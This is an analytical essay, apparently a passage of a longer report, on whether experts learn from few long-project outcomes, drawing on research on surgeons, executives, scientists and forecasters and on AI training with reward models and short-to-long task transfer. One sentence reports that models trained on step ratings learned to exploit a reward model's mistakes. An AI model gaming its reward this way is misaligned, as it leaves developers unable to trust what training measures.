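KC and colleagues explain this by how people assign blame. A surgeon who loses a patient tends to blame bad luck or a difficult case, and so learns little, but is more likely to look for a mistake to avoid when a colleague loses one. Surgeons also seemed to learn more from their own failures once they had more past successes or had seen more colleagues fail.

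The result for colleagues' failures is weak, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A hospital may also change its procedures after a death, which would improve every surgeon's results even if none of them had learned anything. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in four other papers, none of them about surgeons. Gino disputes the finding.

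Organisations seem to learn differently. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 attempts to launch rockets into orbit from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business, organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. A year later, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. The researchers found little "significant organizational learning from success", as quoted in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Each organisation was learning from its own failures, but an engineer who joins a rocket company will have worked on few of its past launches, so most of those failures happened on other people's projects.

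The learning that both studies found may never have happened. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists them among several studies that try to predict each result from running totals of past successes and failures. The paper tests this method on random data, in which nobody could have learned anything, and the results often suggest that failures improved performance. This happens because a run of successes can only end with a failure, so among attempts with the same number of past failures, the one that fails always comes last, when the count of successes is highest. Past successes then seem to cause failure, and past failures seem to prevent it.

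The rocket study shows roughly that pattern, so its evidence is hard to interpret. The surgeons' own results show the opposite pattern, which this error can't easily explain. But running totals also make chance results look statistically significant too often, so the already weak result for colleagues is even more doubtful.

The critics then tested for learning in a different way, using data on about 112,000 liver transplants in the United States. They checked whether a hospital did better in the operation after a patient had died within a day. Instead, the next patient was 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, when the usual risk was about 1.1%. Perhaps the same tired team or faulty equipment was responsible for both deaths. The test found no direct evidence that hospitals learned from their failures, but it covers only the next few operations and would miss lessons that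 take years to learn.

Learning from other people's failures may also depend on someone making sure it happens. Madsen and Desai (2018), in *No Firm Is an Island*, studied large airlines from 1981 to 2011 and found that how quickly they learned from failures depended on how strongly and actively outside bodies such as regulators monitored them. If a regulator investigates a crash and then requires every airline to inspect a part, flying becomes safer without any individual becoming more skilled. Some of the competence people attribute to experienced experts may therefore come from the rules they follow.

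### What written histories leave out

A written case can reach a whole industry, while a mentor can teach only a few people at a time. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the American government on satellites, keeps such cases. *Learning from Other People's Mistakes*, by Cheng and Smith, describes how the corporation's staff record every abnormal reading from a launch and assign an expert to explain it. The corporation introduced this close analysis largely because of a failure in 1999, when heat-protective tape on a connector stopped two stages of a rocket from separating properly. An engineer can learn from this case in five minutes, without going through a similar failure.

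Lessons that are written down may still go unread. When US government auditors questioned NASA's project managers in the early 2000s, many said they didn't know about lessons from the agency's other centres.

Most published histories are also a biased sample. Denrell (2003) argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that people mostly observe companies that have survived, and that books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. This can make a bad strategy look good. Suppose 100 companies follow a bold strategy and 100 a cautious one, with these results:

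| Strategy | Survivors | Profit per survivor | Failures | Loss per failure | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 40 | $10 million | 60 | $10 million | −$2 million |
| Cautious | 90 | $3 million | 10 | $10 million | +$1.7 million |

Anyone who studies only the survivors will see bold companies earning more than three times as much as cautious ones. Reading about more survivors only makes the reader more confident of the wrong answer, because the larger sample has the same bias. Scientists have a similar problem, since journals publish few experiments that didn't work. The 1,250 papers the biologist read during her doctorate describe far more finished projects than she will ever run, but contain little about how projects fail.

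Some skills also seem hard to convey in writing. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. The design had been published, yet Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Some of those earlier builders didn't know which details mattered, so they couldn't have written them down even if they had kept nothing secret.

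Working next to colleagues avoids many of these problems. The biologist sees their failed projects as well as their published ones, and she can ask questions. But she sees at most 175 such cases in a career, and they all come from laboratories much like her own.

### Whose outcomes the knowledge comes from

The feedback view and the transfer view both imply that people can become competent at long projects after finishing few themselves. On the transfer view, this could happen even if nobody had ever finished a long project, whereas the feedback view requires that other people have finished many, so that learners can study the outcomes. For example, reading a report on a failed drug is a short task that takes a biologist an hour, but producing the results in it may have taken ten years and thousands of patients.

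The two views therefore lead to different predictions about new fields. If skill comes mostly from learning from other people's outcomes, the first long projects in a field should go badly, even for people who are excellent at the daily work, and later newcomers should do better with no more practice than the pioneers had. If skill comes mostly from short tasks, the age of the field should matter much less. Fields also tend to gain better instruments and easier funding as they age, so a fair comparison would have to account for both.

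Mentorship doesn't settle the matter, because good mentors pass on what they have learned from long projects and also assign well-chosen small tasks, which they correct within hours. Either kind of help may explain why students of future prizewinners succeeded.

### Substitutes for long episodes in AI training

An AI developer could use people's long experience in much the same way. Cotra listed learning from human demonstrations and feedback among the reasons why effective horizons might be shorter than they seemed. A model can act for a few minutes at a time and still contribute to a distant goal if the feedback on those minutes comes from someone who knows what tends to work.

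Imitation is the simplest method. Developers collect records of experts at work and train the model until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from theirs. If an experienced scientist stops an experiment in the third week, the model can learn from the record to stop similar experiments, without waiting to see how the original would have ended. However, the record often leaves out why the scientist stopped. A model that imitates only the visible steps may also do badly after making a mistake that experts rarely make, because the records don't show how to recover from it.

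Developers can also ask people to rate what the model does. Cotra compares this to raising children. A small child brushes their teeth to please a parent and gets the parent's approval within a minute, though the benefit comes years later. She also describes a model that answers customers' calls, which first learns to predict what human staff said in recorded calls and then improves using ratings from customers or supervisors. For a model that writes code, the feedback could include whether the program runs, whether it passes its tests and what a human reviewer thinks of it.

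People can't rate every step of a long training run, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. Cotra points out that recognising good work may take a much smaller model than doing it. Under the scaling rule in her formula, a reward model with a thousandth of the parameters would need about 1/250 as many data points. Once trained, it could rate the larger model's work as often as the developers liked.

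In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI researchers tested ratings of individual steps. People marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. The researchers trained one reward model on these marks and another only on whether the final answer was correct, then used each to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for the other model. But DeepSeek's researchers, who trained R1-Zero without step ratings, later reported that they had tried them with little success. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether one was right, and models learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

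Judging a step is harder still in a long project. A rater can check a line of algebra as soon as it is written, but whether a researcher was right to drop a question in the third month may depend on what happens over the next two years. Raters' feedback is also limited by what they know. In 1987, a panel of heart specialists would probably have given high marks to a model that prescribed flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, but a trial later found that the drug increased these patients' risk of death.

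Models can also learn directly from records of finished projects. Suppose a model in pre-training reads an accident report that describes a launch, the failure and then the cause. To predict the next sentence, the model has to guess the cause, and it gets feedback immediately. The report covers years of work in a text that takes minutes to read. Historians and investigators also identify slow influences, such as a gradual loss of public trust, that nobody could observe in a fifteen-minute episode. Cotra describes the view that this kind of prediction accounts for almost all training compute, as in the run Shah described to Kokotajlo, but she was very uncertain whether that view was right.

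A model can read far more case histories than any expert, but both miss whatever the histories leave out. One of the early coding assistants Cotra mentions learned from about two million files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A finished file doesn't show the designs its author abandoned. Logs from AI agents could fill some of this gap, because software can record every step of a project whether it succeeds or not, but somebody would still have to run those projects to the end.

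Developers can also reduce the compute needed to train on real outcomes. Cotra notes that a model may need to act only at the start of an episode. If a model spends one subjective day designing a clinical trial and the result arrives three years later, the developer needs compute only for that day, about a thousandth of what running the model throughout would take. The three years still have to pass, unless the trial has already finished. A developer could show the model thousands of old trial designs, ask it to predict the results and score its answers immediately, but would have to make sure that it hadn't already read the results.

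## The view that experts with few outcomes are less competent than they seem

Sceptics reject the second premise of the counting argument, that people with only a few dozen outcomes are competent at long projects. They suspect that many people who run such projects are less competent than they seem, as were the heart specialists who prescribed flecainide in the 1980s. Those specialists had treated thousands of patients and had their colleagues' confidence, but some of their patients would have lived longer without the drug.

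People can also be competent without improving. A biologist could run projects well throughout her career without learning anything from how they turned out. Career records are better evidence about improvement than about competence, because nearly everyone in them has already had years of training.

### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly didn't. They concluded that experience leads to trustworthy intuition only under two conditions:

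1. The environment is regular enough that cues people could notice are reliably related to what happens next.
2. People have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Klein found that commanders at a fire seldom compare options. They usually think of one plan, imagine how it would go, and change it if they see a problem. This works because a building about to collapse shows warning signs, which the commanders have learned to recognise over more than a decade of fires. Similarly, nurses caring for newborns could often detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

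A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets improve their odds. Regularities can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

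The decisions that set a long project's direction rarely meet the condition about feedback. A biologist who chooses a question waits two years for a single result, which also depends on luck. Kahneman and Klein note that financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous. Success at short tasks may therefore make these professionals just as confident about long ones without giving them the skill to do them well.

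However, these conditions apply to intuition, and people who run long projects don't have to rely on it. The biologist has weeks to calculate, read and ask colleagues before she commits to a question. Slow feedback is a good reason to distrust her hunches, but it casts less doubt on a decision she can defend step by step.

Psychologists had already found that expertise varies by profession. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared the professions that researchers had studied.

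| Experts performed well | Experts performed badly | Performance depended on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, and judges of livestock, soil and grain | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

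The professions where experts did well tend to have predictable outcomes, good feedback, and subject matter that stays the same while the expert examines it. Shanteau thought psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about experts because some had mostly studied jobs like clinical psychology and others fields like physics. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, there is now a clear consensus that people can become expert at making decisions, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

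Chief executives, founders and heads of laboratories are not on the list of experts who did well. Physicists are, but much of the research on their expertise used textbook problems, which take minutes. An executive's work includes choosing people, and personnel selectors are among the experts who did badly. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at noticing fraud. A biologist may likewise be excellent at designing experiments and poor at judging which questions will matter.

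### Political forecasts

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who made a living from political or economic analysis to estimate the chances of future events, then compared their estimates with what happened. According to Kahneman and Klein, these experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than most of the experts.

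Kahneman and Klein blame the experts' poor forecasts on the difficulty of predicting their subject rather than on the experts themselves. For example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can work out how. Tetlock's experts did clearly beat one group, undergraduates who had read only a short briefing on each country. So some knowledge helped a great deal, but knowledge beyond what a well-informed reader has hardly helped.

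People did much better at shorter forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events, most of which had an answer within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in how to estimate probabilities improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. The training included advice to start from how often similar events had happened. Each year the team named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters", and about 70% of them were still in the top group a year later, compared with the 2% or so expected if the rankings had been due to luck.

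These volunteers answered many questions and learned their scores within months, so they had the kind of practice that Tetlock's earlier experts lacked. Forecasts over decades can also show some skill. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

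The biologist's projects last two years, which is closer to the time span of the tournament's questions than to 25 years. She can also respond to surprises along the way, which a forecaster can't do after submitting an estimate for a distant date. Tetlock's early results are therefore more worrying for people who set ten-year strategies than for those who run two-year projects.

### How luck and selection can look like learning

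Suppose 1,000 managers run one project after another, and each project succeeds half the time by pure chance. The number who succeed five times in a row is about

1,000 × (½)⁵ ≈ 31

About half of those 31 managers would fail at their next project, even though each could give a sincere account of how they succeeded and a company looking for a new leader would gladly hire any of them.

Even if some managers are skilled, most of those who succeed five times in a row may not be. Suppose 100 of the managers are skilled and succeed 70% of the time, while the other 900 still succeed half the time. About 17 skilled managers and 28 others would succeed five times in a row. If an employer hired one of these 45 at random, the manager's next project would have about a 57% chance of success, compared with 52% for a manager picked at random from all 1,000.

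Institutions also lose people who don't do well, so experienced staff can be better than new staff even if nobody has improved. Suppose a laboratory hires 100 scientists. Half of them succeed at 60% of their projects and half at 40%, and anyone who fails a project has to leave.

| Projects completed so far | Scientists remaining | Average chance of success at the next project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
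| 1 | 50 | 52% |
| 2 | 26 | 54% |
| 5 | 4 | 58% |

A visitor who compared newcomers with veterans would conclude that people learn from each project, even though no scientist's chance of success has changed since their first day.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing each person's later projects with their earlier ones, but selection can then hide a real improvement. Everyone who survives in this laboratory has a perfect early record and can't improve on it later. Because that record is partly luck, it makes them look better than they were.

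### When scientists do their best work

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) made this kind of comparison within careers in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and they measured each paper by its citations after ten years. They found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers, which they call the random-impact rule. If scientists got better at choosing and running projects, that paper should tend to come late in their career.

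Physicists tended to publish their most cited paper within 20 years of starting, but only because they published more papers in those years. The most successful physicists also averaged more citations per paper as their careers went on. The same rise appeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each physicist's papers. They concluded that the rise came from publishing more papers, which gives a scientist more chances of a rare, very highly cited one, and not from growing ability.

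The physicists did differ from one another, however. Sinatra and colleagues describe a paper's citations with the formula

c = Q × p

- c is the number of citations after ten years.
- Q is a fixed number for each scientist, which represents how much they make of whatever project they take on.
- p is the project's potential, which varies from paper to paper by luck and has the same distribution for everyone.

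On a logarithmic scale, luck (p) has a variance of 0.93 and stable differences between scientists (Q) have a variance of 0.21, so Q accounts for about 18% of the variation between papers and luck for the rest. A scientist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations from the same project as an average scientist, while a project one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times as many as a project with average luck.

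Averaged over thirty papers, the variance due to luck falls to about 0.03, well below the 0.21 due to Q, so an observer can tell a stronger scientist from a weaker one fairly reliably. Thirty outcomes may still be too few to learn from, because working out what the weaker scientist should do differently is much harder than identifying who is weaker.

Q hardly changed over a career. The researchers studied 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each and estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of each person's work. For 95% of the physicists, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

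This comparison could miss a moderate improvement by any one person, because with 25 papers in each half, luck alone would typically make the two estimates differ by about 30%. An improvement that most physicists share would be much harder to miss. If the average quality of their papers had risen steadily by 50% over a career, the formula implies that the last paper would be more than twice as likely as the first to be the most cited. The researchers found no such pattern.

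The rule seems to hold in many fields. Sinatra and colleagues found it in six other disciplines, including biology and economics, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that a person's biggest hit can also come at any point in other creative careers. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), the rule held for every group of researchers except university faculty whose careers were lined up by the year they received tenure, a permanent post. Pressure to earn tenure may affect when people publish their best work.

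Other researchers have found that success does vary within careers. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that people's work often has far more impact than usual for a few years, starting at a random point, and then returns to its earlier level. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that Nobel laureates' most cited papers also come closer together than chance would predict. A scientist may have such a streak because they found a good idea and used it in several papers. If they had learned a lasting skill, their work should have stayed at the higher level.

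Scientists may still learn from their projects despite this evidence. Citations measure a paper's success against other papers, so if every scientist improved at the same rate, nobody's citations would rise. Supervisors also chose many physicists' early projects, so those papers may partly reflect the supervisor's skill. If so, a physicist whose Q stays the same after leaving the supervisor has improved. The sample also includes only people who stayed in physics, and their early papers may have been unusually lucky. However, Sinatra and colleagues found that early success only slightly affected how long scientists stayed.

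It's also unclear whether Q measures ability. Sinatra and colleagues say that it could depend on education, the scientist's institution or the size of the field. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that no hidden talent is needed to explain the pattern, because a model in which scientists copy citations at random could produce similar careers. By one estimate, scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists.

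### How much a chief executive matters

Executives complete too few ventures for researchers to split their careers in half. Researchers instead usually measure how much of the variation in company profits is associated with changes of chief executive, after accounting for year, industry and company. Most estimates of this "CEO effect" are around 15%.

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of the measured CEO effect was due to chance. Using about 20 years of data on large American companies, he found a CEO effect of 17.7%. He then replaced every company's profit with a random number and repeated the calculation. No chief executive could have influenced these numbers, but the calculation still produced a CEO effect of 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 4% to 5% of the variation was clearly distinguishable from chance.

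The illusion arises because chief executives serve for only a few years. The average of five random numbers is seldom exactly zero, so some chief executives will seem good and others bad. A simple formula predicts how large the illusion will be:

apparent effect ≈ (number of chief executives − number of companies) / number of yearly results

In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) repeated the analysis with 3,627 chief executives, 1,399 companies and 20,348 yearly results. The formula gives 11% for these numbers, and they found the same figure in random data.

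Quigley and Graffin thought Fitza had drawn the wrong conclusion. A standard correction for the number of averages in the analysis reduced the CEO effect in random data to zero but left an effect of 13% in real data. They preferred a different method, which allows for the noise in judging a person by a few years' results. With it, they estimated the CEO effect at 21.8% in real data and 0.1% in random data.

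Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about luck, the effect is almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method one uses. The earlier tests used random numbers that were independent from year to year, but real luck can last. For example, high oil prices may raise an oil company's profits for four years. If the same person is in charge throughout, it's hard to separate that person's effect on profits from the effect of oil prices with any statistical method.

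The estimates still vary widely. *The CEO in context technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) used another method on 33,996 yearly results and attributed about a third of the variation in profits to chief executives. The share was smaller for chief executives who served longer. Luck would produce the same pattern, because it averages out over a longer tenure, so part of that third may still be luck.

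A more convincing approach is to compare real changes of leadership with fake ones. Koren, Orbán and colleagues (2025) did this in *CEOs and firm performance*, using records of every Hungarian company from 1992 to 2022. They picked random dates at companies whose leader had stayed, treated them as if a new chief executive had arrived, and measured the apparent effect on performance. After allowing for this effect, they found that replacing a chief executive with a better one raised the company's performance by 3%, and choosing a worse one lowered it by 2%. Most of these companies are small, so the effect may differ in large corporations.

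Investors think it matters who runs a company. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) found in *Good and Bad CEOs* that many deaths of chief executives cause large changes in the share price. Some prices fall, but others rise, which suggests that shareholders thought the company would be better off with someone else.

Chief executives probably differ in ability, though researchers disagree about how much. Even a large difference would not show that they learn from their ventures, since some may have been better from the start.

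### Whether executives and founders improve with practice

If leading a company teaches people how to lead companies, someone who has done it before should do better than someone who hasn't. Hamori and Koyuncu (2015), in *Experience Matters?*, tested this on the 501 chief executives who led America's 500 largest listed companies in 2005. About a fifth of them had already led another company. Hamori and Koyuncu compared each company's profits with its industry's for three years after the new leader took over. Companies with experienced leaders did worse by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that experience does harm, but it doesn't suggest a large benefit.

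The companies that hired veterans had been doing as well as the others beforehand, so Hamori and Koyuncu found no sign that boards had chosen veterans for companies in trouble. They think veterans repeat what worked at their last company without noticing that the new one is different. Their finding that results were worst for people who had moved directly from one chief executive job to another, or whose previous company was similar in size or in the same industry, supports this explanation.

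Luck may also help explain why chief executives who have already run a large company do no better than newcomers, although it wouldn't make them do worse. Chief executives who do badly seldom get another large company, so the ones who get another have often been lucky, and their luck is unlikely to last.

*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* gives another reason why experience at one company may not help at the next. It divides chief executives into "leaders", who hold high-level meetings with people from several departments, and "managers", who mostly meet individuals from core departments. Companies run by leaders do better on average, but the study attributes the difference to some companies having the wrong type for their needs. It also finds that a new chief executive takes three years to make a difference. Median tenure is about six years, so many leave soon after they could first see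 whether their approach worked.

Company directors also seem to learn little from choosing chief executives. *Do boards learn to hire?* (Boivie and colleagues, 2025) studied large American companies from 1999 to 2020. Boards whose members had more experience of hiring chief executives did not choose better ones, and if anything chose slightly worse ones. The University of Mississippi's *Experience Does Not Guarantee Success for Hiring CEOs* (2025) reports that most directors make this choice only once or twice. The researchers suspect superstitious learning, in which people copy whatever they did before a success. These directors are experienced business people who presumably learn well in other parts of their work, so the result is consistent with the idea that very few noisy outcomes teach people the wrong lessons.

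The evidence on founders is more mixed. Paul Gompers and colleagues (2010) studied American founders backed by venture capital, and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30% chance of succeeding again. First-time founders had about a 20% chance, and those who had previously failed had barely more.

If finishing a venture taught founders a great deal, those who had failed should have done much better than beginners. People may learn mainly from success, but successful founders may also have been better all along. Gompers and colleagues found that successful founders were good at choosing the right industry at the right time. Their reputation may also help, because customers and suppliers are more willing to deal with someone they expect to succeed.

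Francine Lafontaine and Kathryn Shaw (2016) found better evidence of learning among owners of small shops and service businesses in Texas. After allowing for lasting differences between owners, they still found that businesses lasted longer if the owner had opened one before. But someone whose first shop thrives has less reason to open another. The first shops of repeat owners may therefore have been unusually short-lived, which would make their later ones look like an improvement.

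Shops may also be easier to learn from than large companies. An owner gets sales figures every day, and a second shop in the same town probably resembles the first. But similarity doesn't always help. Hamori and Koyuncu cite two older studies in which experienced founders' companies did better financially, and another in which founders who had started more companies in the same or a related industry were more likely to fail.

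### What experts can do that beginners can't

Most of these studies compare experts with other experts, so they could miss a large advantage that all experts share. Olympic 100-metre finalists often finish within a few tenths of a second of one another, and chance may decide some of the medals, but an untrained adult would finish several seconds behind all of them. Similarly, chief executives might differ by only 3% from other candidates a board would consider, while a randomly chosen adult could ruin the company.

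Experiments that include beginners do find such gaps. In *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, experts and novices solved a complex problem that had some structure but no standard method. The experts used fewer pieces of information but chose more useful ones, and their answers were more accurate and more similar to one another. The researchers argue that the gap is largest for problems of this kind. It should be smaller when a problem has so much structure that anyone can follow the steps, or so little that expertise doesn't help. Much of a biologist's daily work is probably between these extremes, though choosing a research question may be closer to the unstructured one.

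Experts in science and business also produce results that beginners couldn't. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, but no group of beginners could make a new compound, test it safely and run the trials. The physicists whose best papers came at random points in their careers still did physics that very few people can do. So the premise that experts are competent holds if it means they do far better than untrained people.

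These achievements are weaker evidence that individuals choose their projects well. If 1,000 laboratories chose at random from a list of reasonable questions, some would make discoveries, other scientists would build on those, and the field would advance even though nobody was good at choosing. Markets can work similarly when customers keep the better companies in business. A large institution also has equipment, rules and experienced staff that help a project succeed whoever leads it.

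Experts therefore seem most clearly competent at the parts of a project that they practise often and get quick feedback on. This fits the transfer view well, and it also fits the view that people learn much more from feedback during a project than from its final outcome. The random-impact rule is consistent with both views, since scientists would bring most of their skill to their first independent project and gain little from each further outcome.

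The evidence for efficient learning is harder to interpret. Q could be a lasting difference in how well people learn, but a scientist could also have acquired it in graduate school or owe it to a good university. Kokotajlo thinks people need a few long projects before they do well. The physicists' records don't rule this out, because someone who improved sharply over two or three projects and then stopped improving would have a flat record for the rest of a 50-paper career. The findings on directors and chief executives suggest that when outcomes are rare and luck matters a lot, even capable people may learn little, whatever they bring from other work, which doesn't support either view.

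### The standard for an AI system

Predicting when AI will match people at long projects requires knowing how good people are at them. An AI system would need the skill of someone with years of practice to match people at the daily work of research or management, but the standard may be quite low for the rare decisions that set a project's direction. A system could match a typical biologist at choosing research questions even if many of its choices turned out badly.

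Very simple programs already meet this standard in some kinds of judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared professionals' predictions with those of a statistical formula. The formula did better in 63, the professionals in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Professionals do worse mainly when the cues are weak, because a formula weighs them the same way every time.

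A program can even be more accurate than the people it imitates. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used the results of a personality test to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that predicted their judgements. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the people they copied, because they left out the clinicians' inconsistency. So a model that learns from records of experts' decisions may become more accurate than the experts, at least where inconsistency is their main weakness, though it would still copy any mistake they all make.

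Even if an AI system matches one person, copies of it may not be enough to replace a whole field. A thousand biologists choose different questions, so their mistakes partly cancel out and some of them will be right, whereas a thousand copies of one AI system might all choose similar questions and be wrong together. Developers would have to make the copies differ, or make each one better at choosing questions than a typical person.

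Researchers would also struggle to tell whether a system had reached the human standard. Suppose people succeed at half of their long projects and the system succeeds at 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to compare almost 400 projects by people with almost 400 by the system, which is more evidence than any board of directors has about the executives it hires.

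## Whether AI systems trained on short tasks can do long ones

The most direct test of the transfer view in machines is to train an AI system only on short tasks and then test it on longer ones. OpenAI's Dota program gave an early hint that practice over short horizons could help with longer tasks, but it wasn't designed to isolate the effect of length.

### Puzzles that differ only in length

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so Kim and colleagues built tasks that have the same rules and require the same kind of reasoning but take different numbers of actions. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, takes more moves if more of its cells start empty.

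Training on the longer versions of the puzzles was unstable, even though the reasoning was no harder. One reason is that a model that still makes many mistakes hardly ever finishes a long puzzle, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. If 90% of its moves are right, it will make 5 moves without a mistake 59% of the time, but 50 moves only 0.5% of the time. The other reason is credit assignment. When the model fails on the 50th move, training makes all 50 moves less likely, including the good ones.

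Kim and colleagues found two remedies, letting the model make several moves in a single action and setting subgoals along the way. Both made training more stable and improved performance on long puzzles. Models trained on the shorter versions could often solve longer ones without further training. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45.

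This is good evidence for transfer, but only over a small increase in length. If a model solves 90% of puzzles with 30 empty cells and is equally accurate at every move, it should solve about 85% of those with 45. A working year of 2,000 hours is 250 times as long as an eight-hour assignment. By the same calculation, a model that completed 90% of eight-hour assignments would almost never complete a year-long one unless it could notice and repair its mistakes.

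WisPaper also reports that the models performed poorly when a puzzle required a solving technique they hadn't practised. The experiment is therefore evidence that models trained on short tasks can do more of the same work, but not that they can handle the new kinds of step that long projects often involve.

Short practice can also give an agent too little chance to explore. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents learned to use websites with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per task. Agents with the 20-step limit learned more slowly, again because it was hard to tell which steps had mattered. But on a site for managing web content, where an agent has to explore, those trained with long limits did better. On a discussion forum, the limit made little difference.

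### Chains of school problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long tasks out of short ones by linking mathematics word problems written for schoolchildren, so that the answer to one problem became a number in the next. They then trained a small language model on these chains in several ways, rewarding it only if the final answer was right. The table shows the share of chains each version solved.

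| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 35% | 20% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 87% | 37% | 21% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 83% | 43% | 20% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Chains that grew from one problem to five | 86% | 59% | 36% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Training the model on single problems made it better at those but hardly any better at chains of problems, which is some evidence against the transfer view. If mistakes on different problems were independent, the untrained model should have solved 69% of the pairs, about twice as many as it did. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of earlier results.

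Linking the problems may also have made them harder. A sensible sum of money in one problem can become an unrealistic number of pages in a letter in the next, and a model may find such a problem difficult even on its own. So some of the drop from 83% to 35% may not be due to length.

Training only on chains of five didn't work either, because the model solved too few of them to learn much. The best method started with single problems and lengthened the chains in stages. It nearly tripled the success rate on chains of five, and the model solved a few chains of eight, which were longer than any it had practised. Even so, it solved 10% of chains of five. Since it solved 86% of single problems, it would have solved 47% of those chains if its mistakes were independent.

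The stages worked because practice at one length helped a little with the next. A model trained on chains of up to three solved 16% of chains of four, up from 7%, which gave it enough rewards to learn from them. A developer might move from short tasks to long ones in the same way. If each stage doubled the length, eight stages would take a model from eight-hour assignments to a working year. But before the last stage it would have to practise on tasks of 1,000 hours, so training on long tasks would still be necessary, though this kind of transfer makes it easier.

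The researchers assembled the long chains from existing short problems, so they needed no new material. Training on the chains also helped with some quite different work. Success on a set of logic problems rose from 23% to 47%, and on a hard mathematics competition from 5% to 11%, though it fell slightly in geometry. *R-Horizon* (2025), which also chained problems together, found that models trained on chains became better at dividing their reasoning effort between problems, a skill that training on one problem at a time does not reward.

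### A model that learned only short recipes

The strongest result against the transfer view is in Men, Jin and colleagues' *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026). They trained small models from scratch on invented crafts, such as alchemy. In each task, the model had to make a particular item from a set of ingredients, and complex items required making simpler ones first. Short tasks took up to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

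| Training data | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short tasks and 5% of the middle ones | 94% | 52% | 1.3% |
| Short tasks, middle tasks and 5% of the long ones | 91% | 47% | 11% |
| Short tasks, middle tasks and half of the long ones | 99% | 90% | 79% |

The model in the top row was very good at short tasks and almost useless at longer ones. A little training on medium-length tasks then made a large difference. Men and colleagues conclude that models can't easily combine the parts of a longer task on their own, but that a small amount of training on longer tasks teaches them to. This resembles Kokotajlo's view that people need to complete at least a few projects of similar length before they do well.

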